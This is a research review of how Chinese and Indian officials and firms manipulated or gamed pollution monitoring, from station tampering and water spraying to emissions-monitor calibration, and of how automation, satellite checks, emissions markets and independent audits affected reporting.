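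Poorer and dirtier cities underreported more. A city one standard deviation above average in income per person was 12 percentage points less likely to show a significant jump. A city one standard deviation above average in true pollution, as estimated by the neural network, was 18 points more likely to show one, and its jump was about 20 µg/m3 larger. This pattern fits falsification, since officials in dirty cities had more to fear from honest reports. But it would also appear if dirty cities had worse winter haze, so it adds little to the case against the weather explanation.

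The share of a city's civil servants convicted in a national campaign, used as a measure of local corruption, did not predict underreporting by itself. The characteristics of city leaders mattered less than those of the city. Among the 74 cities, those whose party secretaries had a degree in science or engineering had less manipulation, but this relationship disappeared in the larger group.

### Masks and air filters

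Residents used official readings to decide how to protect themselves, so underreporting could harm their health as well as mislead the central government. Greenstone and colleagues cite an estimate that a permanent 35 µg/m3 increase in PM10 shortens the average life in China by 2.24 years. At that rate, the year-round correction of 24.4 µg/m3 corresponds to about 1.6 years. This estimate covers the harm from the unreported pollution, only part of which residents would have avoided by knowing the true figure.

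The researchers used searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, to see whether people reacted to the new data. According to Garnache and colleagues' summary of the published results, searches for anti-haze masks rose 200 percent after automation and searches for air filters rose 28 percent. Searches are only a proxy for purchases, but after automation, sales on the online marketplace Taobao tended to be higher in months with more searches. Barwick and colleagues had sales data for 50 cities and found that purchases of air purifiers almost doubled within a year of a city joining the network.

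Searches may have increased for reasons other than more accurate PM10 readings. Automation also brought many cities their first official PM2.5 figures, and news about pollution surged at the same time. The *People's Daily*, the government's newspaper, mentioned smog on two days a month in 2012 and on 16 in 2013. In northern China, people could also see the haze from their windows. Searches increased more in cities that had manipulated their data, which suggests that some residents were learning that their air was worse than they had thought. But these cities may also have received more news coverage, and Greenstone and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of the coverage from that of the more accurate readings.

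### Why a closed gap does not mean that manipulation ended

If true pollution did not change on the day of the switch, the jump in reported pollution equals how much the gap between true and reported levels shrank. It equals the whole earlier gap only if the automatic readings were accurate. Suppose a city's true PM10 level is 120 µg/m3 and officials used to report 80. After automation they can't edit the readings, but they send trucks to spray water near the monitor, which then reads 115. The jump is 35, and a gap of 5 remains. A city with a true level of 115 would show the same jump if its officials used to report 80 and then stopped cheating.

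The study supports the claim that automation sharply reduced how much officials underreported pollution by changing or leaving out readings. EPIC, the University of Chicago institute that Greenstone directed, went further and announced that better data had "rooted out manipulation". The study's checks would not detect attempts to clean the air around a monitor, because the resulting readings can vary naturally and need not cluster at a cutoff.

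Later research suggests that some of the gap remained. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* that pollution fell by 3.2 percent close to automated monitors compared with areas farther away. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann (2021) compared official PM2.5 readings with American ones in five cities and found signs of misreporting between 2015 and 2017. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, the central government transferred operation of the monitors from local authorities to private firms because of concerns about tactics such as spraying water near stations.

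## What did local governments do once they could no longer edit the readings?

Automation stopped local officials from editing the readings, but they were still held accountable for them. Axbard and Deng (2020), in *Informed Enforcement*, describe how the environment ministry agreed on particle targets for 2017 with all 31 provinces. To lower their readings, Chinese cities punished polluters, cleaned up mainly around the monitors, and interfered with the air that reached the sensors.

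### Penalties for firms near a monitor

Axbard and Deng studied 177 smaller cities that got their first monitors, a total of 552, at the start of 2015. They collected about 55,000 enforcement records from 2010 to 2017, about 22,000 of them for air pollution, and matched them where they could to a list of 36,106 manufacturing firms. They then compared how penalties changed for firms near a monitor and firms farther away.

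After the monitors arrived, the yearly chance of an air-pollution penalty rose by 0.78 percentage points more for firms within 10 kilometers of one than for firms farther away. Axbard and Deng call this a 60 percent increase, relative to the average chance of 1.3 percent over the whole period. Relative to the pre-2015 average of about 0.67 percent, the chance more than doubled. The effect was strongest within 5 kilometers and disappeared beyond 15. Suspensions of production, orders to replace equipment and fines became more common, but warnings did not.

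The central government had set strict rules for where the monitors went, and before they were installed, penalties near their future sites had not been rising faster than elsewhere. Penalties for water and solid-waste violations did not increase near the monitors either. These facts suggest that officials were responding to the air readings rather than simply becoming stricter in the city center.

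Rain removes particles from the air, so the monitors recorded about 5 percent less pollution in wetter years. In those years, the effect of a nearby monitor on penalties was about half as large as in drier ones. Axbard and Deng see this as more efficient enforcement, because officials acted when pollution was worse. But rain doesn't reduce a factory's emissions, and the same factory was apparently more likely to escape a penalty when rain had lowered the reading.

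Officials also focused their enforcement on major polluters. Among firms near a monitor, those on a national list of major polluters were much more likely than others to receive a suspension, an equipment order and a fine in the same year.

Mayors' career prospects mattered too. Chinese mayors retire at 60 and must serve at least three years in a post, so mayors over 57 at the 2018 National People's Congress, when the government decided promotions, had little chance of being promoted. The effects of an additional monitor were 50 to 100 percent smaller under these mayors. Public pressure seems to have mattered less, since additional monitors hardly changed how often residents searched online for pollution-related terms.

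### Did whole cities become cleaner?

Axbard and Deng measured pollution by averaging satellite readings of aerosol optical depth over each city's whole territory, including the surrounding countryside. They compared cities with different numbers of monitors, which government rules set according to city size. Each additional monitor raised the number of firms penalized by 13 to 19 percent and lowered citywide pollution by about 3 percent. Comparing only cities just above and just below a size cutoff gave similar results for pollution. In the published version, Axbard and Deng (2024) again report that monitoring increased enforcement and reduced total pollution.

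The estimated improvement in air quality ranges from roughly 1 to 8 percent, depending on the measure. The 3 percent figure comes from an estimated drop of about 0.03 in AOD, which Axbard and Deng treat as a percentage because AOD is a logarithm. But it is the logarithm of the light that gets through the air, so the figure means that about 3 percent more light reached the ground, not that pollution fell by 3 percent. The drop was about 8 percent of the average AOD of 0.34. Axbard and Deng's own conversion to PM2.5 gives a drop of 0.41 to 0.64 µg/m3 per monitor, or roughly 1 percent.

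Private operators took over the stations in 2016, although cities later gained influence over some of them through other contracts. After the transfer, the same change in AOD was associated with a 40 percent larger change in reported PM2.5, and an additional monitor had a larger effect on both penalties and pollution than before. Axbard and Deng suggest that cities had been manipulating the data and switched to enforcement when manipulation became harder. They are cautious because all the stations changed hands at about the same time and the effect of the monitors may simply have grown over the years.

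### Cleaning the air around the monitors

According to news reports that Axbard and Deng collected, some cities drew special zones around their monitors and sent in teams of inspectors. Some cities recruited volunteers to check nearby restaurants.

Yang and colleagues calculated the 3.2 percent fall in pollution near automated monitors, relative to areas farther away, from satellite estimates of PM2.5 for small squares of land across China from 2008 to 2017. Pollution in the two kinds of area had followed similar trends before automation. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a summary for policymakers, defines "near" as within 3 kilometers. Within that distance, satellites also became 10.1 percent less likely to detect heat from industrial activity, relative to unmonitored areas.

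Cities were often open about targeting the areas near the monitors. The researchers found 121 government documents from 72 cities that named measures to take there, such as dust control, traffic restrictions and limits on coal use.

Automation had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on pollution across whole cities. The improvement was largest near the monitors and faded steadily with distance. If cities had moved factories away from the monitors to the outskirts, pollution should have risen somewhere farther out, so it seems more likely that they cut pollution more near the monitors than elsewhere.

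Axbard and Deng's finding of citywide improvement can be reconciled with this result because the two studies make different comparisons. Yang and colleagues asked whether a city became cleaner after automation, while Axbard and Deng asked whether cities with more monitors improved more. In Axbard and Deng's data, pollution hardly changed in cities assigned a single monitor. Even the closest quarter of firms there were typically about 40 kilometers from the monitor, compared with 10 kilometers in cities assigned six. To improve its readings, a city with six monitors has to clean much more of its territory than a city with one, where cleaning a single neighborhood can be enough.

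### Gaming or sensible targeting?

Reducing pollution near a monitor makes the air healthier for the many people who live there. The stations in Axbard and Deng's study stood in each city's built-up area, at sites chosen to represent local pollution. A city with a limited budget might reasonably start in the same districts even if no one were measuring pollution there.

The reporting gap still grows, although every reading is accurate. Suppose a share w of residents live near monitors and a cleanup lowers pollution there by c. The recorded average falls by c, but the pollution that the average resident breathes falls by only w·c. The gap therefore grows by

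Δg = (1 − w)·c.

Suppose PM2.5 is 50 µg/m3 throughout a city, and the city lowers it by 3.2 percent only near the monitors, which then record 48.4. If 30 percent of residents live in those areas, the average resident breathes 49.5. The city reports a 3.2 percent improvement, but its residents' average exposure has fallen by only about 1 percent. The American monitors that ran one day in six had the same problem, except that they missed pollution on other days rather than in other places.

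Officials seem to have cared about the readings at least as much as about health. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation, and in cities whose leaders had better prospects of promotion. Areas near the monitoring sites began to improve faster than others only after the monitors were automated, although people had lived there all along. However, national targets became stricter in the same years, so some of the new effort might have gone to crowded districts anyway.

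The local government's motive hardly matters to people who live near the stations, but it matters more to everyone else, because the central government uses the readings to decide which cities to reward and may conclude that a policy worked when it only worked near the stations. Monitors are also more common in richer, urban areas, so the policy disproportionately benefits people there. Yang and colleagues recommend checking the stations' readings against data from satellites and mobile monitors.

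The most useful test of a cleanup is probably how far the cleaner air extends. A ban on coal boilers within 3 kilometers of a station may benefit tens of thousands of people. The monitor may show the same improvement when the cleanup reaches only 20 meters, but almost no one benefits.

### Cotton in the samplers

In February 2016, an automatic air-quality station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an moved to the roof of a university building. Li Sen, who headed the district's air monitoring unit, used the move to obtain a key and memorize the password, according to the court summary published by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. Li and his staff stuffed cotton into the samplers that draw in outdoor air. The station still sent its readings to Beijing every hour as designed, but they no longer matched the outdoor air.

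Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that four employees tampered with equipment 28 times in February and early March. Li told the court that the director of the district's environmental bureau had ordered them "to do whatever it takes". The director replied that he had only tolerated the tampering.

The national monitoring center noticed unusually low readings during a routine audit on March 5. The court compared the station's PM10 readings with the average of its neighbors:

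| Time | Chang'an station (µg/m3) | Nearby stations (µg/m3) |
|---|---|---|
| March 5, 7 p.m. | 361 | 316 |
| March 5, 10 p.m. | 213 | 361 |
| March 6, 4 p.m. | 188 | 318 |
| March 6, 5 p.m. | 426 | 310 |
| March 6, 7 p.m. | 309 | 304 |

On March 6, the reading more than doubled in an hour while readings at nearby stations barely changed, perhaps because someone had just taken the cotton out. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* notes that the officials sometimes removed the cotton when the readings became too low and put it back when pollution rose.

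In June 2017, the court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system. It reasoned that the sampler was part of the system and that blocking it distorted the data. Two officials from another Xi'an district, Yanliang, received 17 and 19 months for doing the same. Their station had recorded about 15 µg/m3 of PM2.5 while others in the district recorded more than four times as much.

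The prison sentences did not deter officials in Linfen, a city in the coal province of Shanxi. They were under pressure because the city's sulfur dioxide had exceeded 1,000 µg/m3 four times in January 2017. *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018), a China Daily article, reports that the head of the city's environmental bureau told a subordinate that March to find ways to "beautify" the data. Over the following year, a group tampered with six stations more than 100 times. They were promised 3,000 yuan a month and given masks, hats and helmets to hide their identities.

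The tampering in Linfen began after private operators took over the national stations, and it lasted almost a year. In March 2018, the monitoring center reported abnormal data to the ministry, which sent inspectors. A court then sentenced five people, including the former bureau head, to between six months and two years in prison, and 11 others to between four and six months of detention. According to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*, the authorities had already detained someone for interfering with monitors in Linfen, but the city's leaders had still not set up safeguards. The city later promised to keep everyone but staff at least 20 meters from the stations.

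Officials in Beijing first noticed the fraud in both cities by looking at the data. Comparing stations works well when one station's readings suddenly diverge from its neighbors', but less well when people tamper with several stations at once, which may be one reason Linfen's fraud lasted longer. Someone who lowered a station's readings by a steady 10 percent would also be harder to catch than someone who halved them overnight.

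The court cases show that tampering happened, but not how common it was. The cases that the monitoring center has caught exclude any successful fraud, so they can't support its head's claim that no falsification could escape detection (China Daily, 2020).

### Water spraying in China and Delhi

Spraying water near monitors is a subtler method, because cities also spray legitimately to control dust. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* cites the Chinese ministry's reports that this was a common tactic. In autumn 2017, the environmental bureau directors of Xinyu and Xinyang hired people to tamper with one station in each city, using cotton yarn and trucks that spray a fine mist. Using satellite data, Yang and colleagues found that the air near monitors became more humid after automation. This is consistent with widespread spraying, but it can't show whether a city was trying to settle dust in the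 district or to lower one reading.

A dispute in Delhi involves the same ambiguity. In October 2025, the opposition Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) circulated a video of municipal tankers spraying mist around the air monitoring station at Anand Vihar and accused the government of fraud. A reporter from The Tribune visited and saw sprinkling close to the equipment. When other journalists visited for Newslaundry's *Oct 27, 2025* (2025), the trucks had gone but the ground was wet. A driver about 50 meters away told them that crews had been instructed to avoid the station after the video spread. *India's capital accused of tampering with air quality readings* (Dasgupta, 2025) includes a photograph of a truck spraying toward another station, in Jahangirpuri.

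The governing Bharatiya Janata Party replied that the sprinkling was ordinary dust control, according to Business Today's *Delhi Pollution Row* (2025). Reporters have confirmed that trucks sprayed water near stations, but not why the trucks were there or how much the readings changed. The driver's remark hints at manipulation, but a city that was only controlling dust might also have withdrawn its trucks to end an embarrassing story.

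The AAP repeated the accusation in November 2026 and sought legal action against Delhi's chief minister, according to Hindustan Times' *AAP alleges AQI data manipulation in Delhi* (2026). Days later, many stations reportedly stopped sending data on the night of Diwali, when people set off fireworks, while the working stations recorded severe pollution. Hindustan Times' *‘Delhi AQI crossed 3,000’* (2026) carries these reports and the party's new allegation of fraud. As in Jersey City, the missing readings lower the recorded average, whatever caused the gaps.

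The Delhi government could answer the accusation by publishing where and when its trucks spray. If they spray streets near monitors far more often than equally dusty streets elsewhere, dust control is a poor explanation. The question may soon become harder to settle, because the government plans to add 2,524 mist sprayers, according to *Mist spray falls short in Delhi pollution fight* (Verma, 2026).

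### Comparing official and American readings

Turiel and Kaufmann looked for signs of tampering without relying on officials to catch it. In each of five cities, they averaged the official stations' PM2.5 readings for each hour from January 2015 to June 2017, giving more weight to stations closer to the American monitor. They then estimated the usual relationship between this average and the American readings, and flagged hours that departed from it so much that chance would produce only one such hour in a hundred.

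| City | Flagged hours expected by chance | Flagged hours found | Share in which the official reading was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 208 | 310 | 63.5% |
| Shenyang | 201 | 293 | 78.8% |
| Shanghai | 196 | 189 | 48.7% |
| Guangzhou | 203 | 273 | 67.8% |
| Chengdu | 204 | 325 | 73.2% |
| All five | 1,012 | 1,390 | 67.8% |

Every city except Shanghai had more flagged hours than expected, and in most of them the official reading was too low. Turiel and Kaufmann conclude that some officials kept underreporting, mainly when pollution was high.

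Differences in location, weather or maintenance could also cause two monitors' readings to differ without any tampering. As a check, Turiel and Kaufmann applied their method to five pairs of neighboring stations in Taiwan, where they had no reason to suspect fraud, and found no significant excess of flagged hours. When they tested it on Xinyu and Xinyang, it flagged the months of known tampering in both cities, but also some earlier periods. Turiel and Kaufmann take the earlier flags as signs of undetected fraud, though they could equally be false alarms.

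The Taiwan test doesn't answer every objection, because it compares one station with another, whereas the Chinese comparison sets a single American monitor against an average of eight to twelve stations. If smoke drifts past the embassy for an hour, the American reading jumps but the official average hardly moves, so the hour looks underreported. Readings spike upward more easily than they drop, because they can't fall below zero. Honest data could therefore contain more hours in which the official average seems too low than too high, although this would not explain why Shanghai had no such imbalance.

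The evidence that underreporting was worse on dirty days is also weaker than it looks. Turiel and Kaufmann used the American reading to measure how dirty an hour was, but they also flagged an hour as underreported when the American reading was high compared with the official one. Flagged hours would therefore tend to look dirty even if no one had falsified either monitor's readings.

The discrepancies are small even at face value. The method flagged 1.4 percent of hours, and the American readings in those hours were on average about 13 µg/m3 higher than the usual relationship implied. Spread over all hours, the difference is less than 0.2 µg/m3. But the method can't detect a constant bias, because it treats any steady difference between the monitors as normal. The American readings were slightly higher throughout, which could be because the embassy and consulates are centrally located or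 because officials regularly understated their readings by a small amount.

Turiel and Kaufmann acknowledge that two earlier studies found no such problem after 2012. Liang and colleagues found that official readings in the same five cities were not lower than American ones between 2013 and 2015. Stoerk tested the digits in Beijing's data and concluded that manipulation had probably ended. Neither result rules out tampering for a few hours at a time. But occasional tampering could not have produced the reported improvement in China's air, because American monitors also recorded a fall in PM2.5 of more than 25 percent between 2013 and 2017.

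## Are automatic monitors inside factories reliable?

Officials in Xi'an had to obtain a key before they could distort the air-quality station's readings. A factory already has access to its continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS), because the instruments are on its own premises and it usually pays for them. But regulators can use a CEMS to see how much a single plant emits each hour, which they can't learn from a city station.

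### How a reading gets from the chimney to the regulator

In a typical gas monitoring system, a probe draws a small stream of gas out of the chimney. Filters remove the dust, and a dryer removes the water. An analyzer shines light through the gas and measures how much of the light the sulfur dioxide (SO2) absorbs. A computer at the plant converts this signal into a concentration, averages it over a minute or an hour, and sends the average to the regulator's server.

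Particle monitors often sit inside the chimney itself. One common type is a metal rod that picks up a small electric charge from the particles that hit it. The charge means nothing until someone calibrates the instrument. A laboratory takes samples from the chimney by hand and weighs the dust, and technicians then find the line that best converts the signal into the laboratory's results:

emissions = m × signal + c.

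Every later reading depends on m and c. Suppose the correct values are m = 2 and c = 0, but someone enters m = 1. The monitor will report half the plant's true emissions. Its readings will still rise and fall with production, and no data will go missing, so nothing in the record will look odd.

A regulator who limits the total mass of pollution also needs to know how much gas leaves the chimney. If the gas contains 150 milligrams of particles per cubic meter and moves at 5 meters a second through a chimney with a cross-section of half a square meter, the plant emits 1.35 kilograms of particles an hour. Entering a speed of 4 meters a second instead of 5 would lower the reported emissions by a fifth.

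| Stage | What can go wrong by accident | What a dishonest plant could change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which chimneys to monitor | A boiler has no monitor | How much it runs the unmonitored boiler |
| Sampling | Dust clogs the probe | The gas that reaches the probe |
| Calibration | The instrument drifts | The values of m and c |
| Conversion to mass | The flow meter is wrong | The gas speed it enters |
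| Transmission | The power or internet fails | Which hours go missing |

Plants take part in most of these stages. Dialogue Earth explains that large polluters in China have to install and maintain their own monitors or hire a contractor to do it. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar arrangement in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat. Each plant bought a monitor from a vendor, who helped install it. An environmental laboratory took the samples for calibration, and the state regulator's software calculated m and c.

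The regulator had good reason to take over calibration. In 2017, it found that monitors calibrated by the plants consistently showed less pollution than earlier manual inspections had. It ordered independent calibrations, which gave very different values of m and c and much higher emissions. Careless mistakes would have made some monitors read too high and others too low. The errors mostly favored the plants, which suggests that at least some were deliberate.

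The instruments themselves can work well. In 967 comparisons, a CEMS reading one standard deviation higher was associated with a manual sample 0.88 standard deviations higher. Because this analysis compared each plant only with itself, it shows that the monitors followed changes in pollution, but it would not have detected a monitor that always read 50 milligrams too low.

Long gaps in the data are another problem. Indian guidelines allow a monitor to stop reporting for up to 72 hours, after which the regulator may order the plant to shut down. CEEW, an Indian research institute, found that gaps longer than 72 hours made up less than 7 percent of all gaps in 2019 and 2020 but more than 92 percent of the missing hours. Brief faults therefore can't explain most of the missing data, though pandemic closures may account for some of the long gaps. In 2020, data availability averaged 10 percent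 in the state of Assam and 67 percent in Meghalaya, the best-performing state.

### Chinese power plants and the July 2014 deadline

For most factories, a regulator has no second measurement to compare with the CEMS. Karplus and colleagues used satellite readings of SO2 as a second measurement for some Chinese power plants. They collected stack readings from 256 coal power plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai between November 2013 and July 2016, a period that includes July 2014, when the SO2 limit was tightened. For the satellite comparison, they used only the 35 relatively isolated plants.

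They estimated the change at the deadline separately for the two kinds of readings, after removing each plant's average for the year and the usual seasonal pattern. The satellite estimates also account for weather. If plants really released less SO2, both kinds of readings should fall.

| Isolated plants | New limit (mg/m3) | Change in stack readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
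| Less polluted regions | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Most polluted and populous regions | 50 | −50.9% | +0.4% (not significant) |

The study treats these logarithmic changes as percentages. In ordinary percentages, the stack readings fell by about 28 percent and the satellite readings by 19 percent under the looser limit, and the stack readings fell by about 40 percent under the stricter one.

Even if plants report honestly, the satellite should show a smaller fall in SO2 than the stack monitors, because it also picks up emissions from other nearby sources. When Karplus and colleagues included only plants with at least 70 percent of local generating capacity, rather than half, the two estimates of the fall in less polluted regions almost matched, at 26.8 percent for the stacks and 27.0 percent for the satellite. This suggests that the method works and that these plants mostly reported honestly.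 Where the limit was strictest, the satellite still showed no improvement.

Plants in the strict regions had more reason to cheat, since cutting SO2 to 50 milligrams was difficult and expensive, especially for small plants with old boilers. The penalties for falsifying data had also been lower than those for exceeding the standard. Plants sometimes stopped sending data, for 19 days on average, and reported a problem with their pollution controls. Reported compliance improved substantially after these gaps in the strict regions but hardly changed elsewhere. This is also suspicious, because plants could have used the time to adjust their monitors, although repairing a broken scrubber would produce the same pattern.

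The mismatch between stack and satellite readings has several other possible explanations. A plant could have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor, making the total misleading even though every reading was accurate. Because the stack monitors recorded only concentrations, a plant could also have halved its reading while releasing twice as much exhaust gas, which would have left the satellite reading unchanged. Nearby factories could have increased their emissions too. Karplus and colleagues found no sign of this in those factories' CEMS data, but the factories ran those monitors themselves, so these data could be unreliable for the same reason.

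The sample from the strict regions also has only 190 monthly observations, or about seven or eight plants at the study's average of about 26 observations per plant. If the standard errors are accurate, the true change in satellite readings could have been anywhere from a fall of about 17 percent to a rise of about 22 percent. The fall in stack readings could have been as small as 4 percent or larger than 60 percent. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but a few unusual plants could have produced much of the difference.

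If plants falsified their data, they did so only to a limited extent. In the strict regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit dropped from 100 percent to about half when the new standard took effect, and nearly half of the plants still didn't comply in June 2016. A plant with full control over its readings would have had little reason to report so many violations. Some plants may have understated how far they were over the limit, or only a few may have cheated. Karplus and colleagues call manipulation "plausible" in these regions, which seems about right.

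### Prosecutions and forged checks

In March 2026, China's Supreme People's Court and Supreme People's Procuratorate broadened the rules for prosecuting people at major polluters who falsify automatic readings or interfere with monitors while discharging pollution. The rules already covered SO2 and several other pollutants, and now also cover particles, volatile organic compounds, total nitrogen and total phosphorus. The revision also made clear that individuals as well as companies can commit the offense.

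Recent cases in Shenzhen involved the checks meant to keep automatic readings accurate. In July 2026, officials in the city's Longhua district investigated a contractor maintaining an automatic wastewater monitor. They found that it had not properly carried out the required comparisons with real water samples and reference solutions, and had forged the time of a comparison test dated May 13. In April, officials in Pingshan district had caught a testing firm reporting moisture measurements without taking samples. Neither finding shows that a monitor's readings were false. But without comparison tests, nobody will notice when readings become false, whether through neglect or fraud.

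Regulators can also search the readings for signs of tampering. *Machine learning classifiers to detect data pattern change of continuous emission monitoring* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a chemical industrial park. Like the comparisons between city stations, such software detects sudden changes better than a steady bias.

### Do inspectors use the data?

A regulator who receives accurate readings still has to act on them. Almond and Zhang, who also worked on the power-plant study, designed a randomized trial with China's national inspection program to test whether inspectors would act on such readings. J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China* describes the trial, which covers 297 firms and ran from 2021 to 2024.

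The researchers collected hourly readings for three air pollutants and three water pollutants. They looked for firms that exceeded their limits and for suspicious patterns, such as the same reading repeated many times. They passed the data and possible violations for a randomly chosen group of firms to the national inspectors, but did not report the other firms. Without this information, inspectors rely heavily on complaints from residents, which take time to check and sometimes come from a firm's competitors.

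The trial should show whether hourly data leads to more inspections and cleaner air. Its measurements of local air pollution will be especially important, because a firm that learns inspectors are watching its CEMS could either cut its emissions or falsify its readings more carefully. As of September 2026, J-PAL still listed the results as forthcoming.

### Monitors without penalties in Gujarat

Two experiments in Surat come closer to an answer. In the first, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board required 373 plants, most of them textile factories, to install CEMS for particles. After a pilot with 11 plants, it randomly assigned the rest to groups with different installation deadlines. Greenstone and colleagues compared the 141 plants in the first group with the 139 in the last.

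From March 2018, the regulator used the data to put increasing pressure on the worst polluters. Each week, it texted and emailed the five highest-emitting plants among those over the limit. A plant that stayed on the list for a second week received a letter, and after a third week it had to meet with officials. After a fourth, inspectors visited and took a sample by hand. Plants that sent too little data faced the same steps.

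The regulator could not punish a plant based on its CEMS readings, because Indian law recognized only samples taken in person. A plant that ignored the messages therefore risked no penalty until inspectors came, and even then it only had to be clean on the day of the visit.

The monitors made no detectable difference to pollution. The late group sent no CEMS data, so the researchers used other measures, including manual samples and the darkness of the smoke. In an online appendix to a later study, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2024) analyzed 796 of the regulator's samples from 197 plants. Particle concentrations were about 6 percent lower at plants that had installed CEMS, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

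They conclude that CEMS had no effect by itself. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a 21 percent fall in pollution to a 13 percent rise. About 40 percent of the late group had also installed monitors by the end, although they weren't sending data. If owning a monitor made those plants more careful, the comparison would understate the monitors' effect. Still, the result gives no reason to expect much from monitors when plants aren't penalized for the readings.

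### What changed when readings cost money

For the second experiment, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to create a market for particle emissions in Surat (*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, 2025). They randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left 156 under the existing rules. Both groups had to have CEMS, but only the plants in the market paid for the emissions their monitors recorded.

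The regulator capped the market plants' total emissions and issued one permit for each kilogram. It gave away 80 percent of the permits in proportion to the size of each plant's boilers and sold the rest. Plants could then trade permits with each other. At the end of each period of roughly a month, a plant needed enough permits to cover its recorded emissions. If it didn't have enough, it paid 200 rupees for each kilogram it couldn't cover, out of a deposit it had already made.

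Suppose a plant holds permits for 1,000 kilograms but emits 1,200. At a typical price of 10 rupees a kilogram, it can buy the missing permits for 2,000 rupees, while the fine would be 40,000. If it can cut emissions for less than 10 rupees a kilogram, it will do that instead of buying permits.

The regulator enforced the fines from the first period, when one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456 and had to pay 652,000 rupees. The regulator also closed the plant for two weeks because it failed to pay its deposit. Over ten periods, plants held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 percent of the time. Before the experiment, only 66 percent of the same plants had met the ordinary limit on concentrations.

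Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others (18 to 27 percent when converted exactly from the study's logarithms), depending on the assumptions made about missing data. The market also made a given reduction in pollution an estimated 11 percent cheaper, because plants that could cut emissions cheaply made more of the cuts.

Better monitoring was only one cause of the fall. The cap also turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and the regulator lowered it from 280 tons a month to 170 when permits proved cheap. The experiment therefore can't show what fines based on CEMS readings would have achieved under the old limits. Gujarat has since begun a second market in Ahmedabad, and the neighboring state of Maharashtra is developing one for SO2, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

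### How the market dealt with missing data

A plant that pays for every recorded kilogram has an obvious reason to switch its monitor off. The regulator therefore filled in missing readings, with higher values for plants that had sent less data:

| Share of the week's data that arrived | Value for each missing hour |
|---|---|
| More than 95% | The chimney's average for that week |
| 80–95% | A level that its readings exceeded only 25% of the time that week |
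| 50–80% | A level that its readings exceeded only 10% of the time that week |
| 1–50% | The same 10% level, but from the three months before the period |
| Less than 1% | 8.08 kilograms an hour |

At the last rate, a plant that sent no data for a week needed 1,357 permits, more than the average plant used in a month. Market plants sent data more reliably than the others throughout the experiment, as would be expected under this rule.

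The rule left some room for gaming. A plant could lose up to 5 percent of its data, or about eight hours a week, and have those hours counted at its average emissions. If it dropped the data from its dirtiest hours, it would need fewer permits. A very large plant that normally emitted 12 kilograms an hour would even have gained by sending no data, although the regulator would almost certainly have noticed.

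The rule could also hurt honest plants, because it made no exception for power cuts or broken equipment. When the market reopened after the pandemic lockdown, many plants were still closed and sent no data, so the rule assigned them high emissions. They complained, and the regulator gave them extra permits. Without these permits, 37 plants would have been in violation.

Missing readings could also have biased the experiment's result. Greenstone and colleagues tested how the result would change if market plants had been unusually dirty while their monitors were off and the other plants had emitted their usual average. If the market plants' missing readings had all been at a level they otherwise exceeded only a fifth of the time, the estimated reduction would still have been about 17 percent. At a level they exceeded only a tenth of the time, it would have been about 10 percent and no longer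 statistically significant. The gaps could therefore account for the result only if market plants had done much of their dirtiest work while their monitors were off.

A more serious concern is that the 20 to 30 percent figure comes from the plants' own monitors. Unlike the other plants, market plants had a new reason to make their monitors read low, because each recorded kilogram now cost them money. If true emissions fell by 10 percent and monitors began to read 15 percent too low, readings would fall by about 24 percent. Market plants didn't install more pollution controls than the others, so any real reduction would have to come from running existing equipment more or changing filters more often, which is harder to verify than new equipment.

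Plants bought permits throughout the experiment, which is somewhat reassuring because they would have had little reason to do so if they could easily have falsified their readings. But permits usually cost between 5 and 16 rupees a kilogram, while engineers had estimated that reducing particles would cost an average of 10 to 40. Perhaps cleaning up was cheaper than the engineers thought, or perhaps some plants falsified their readings instead. The best way to tell would be for someone independent of the plants to sample the chimneys in both groups without warning and compare the results with the CEMS readings.

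## When do outside auditors tell the truth?

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in Gujarat that used this kind of unannounced, independent sampling to check private auditors' reports. The experiment also tested whether auditors became more honest when plants no longer chose and paid them.

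### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

The High Court of Gujarat introduced environmental audits in 1996 because inspections seemed to be failing. Every year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified audit firm. Its staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Among other safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports.

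Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, so auditors known to be lenient could expect more work.

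### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
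- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew these backchecks could happen, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the backchecks.

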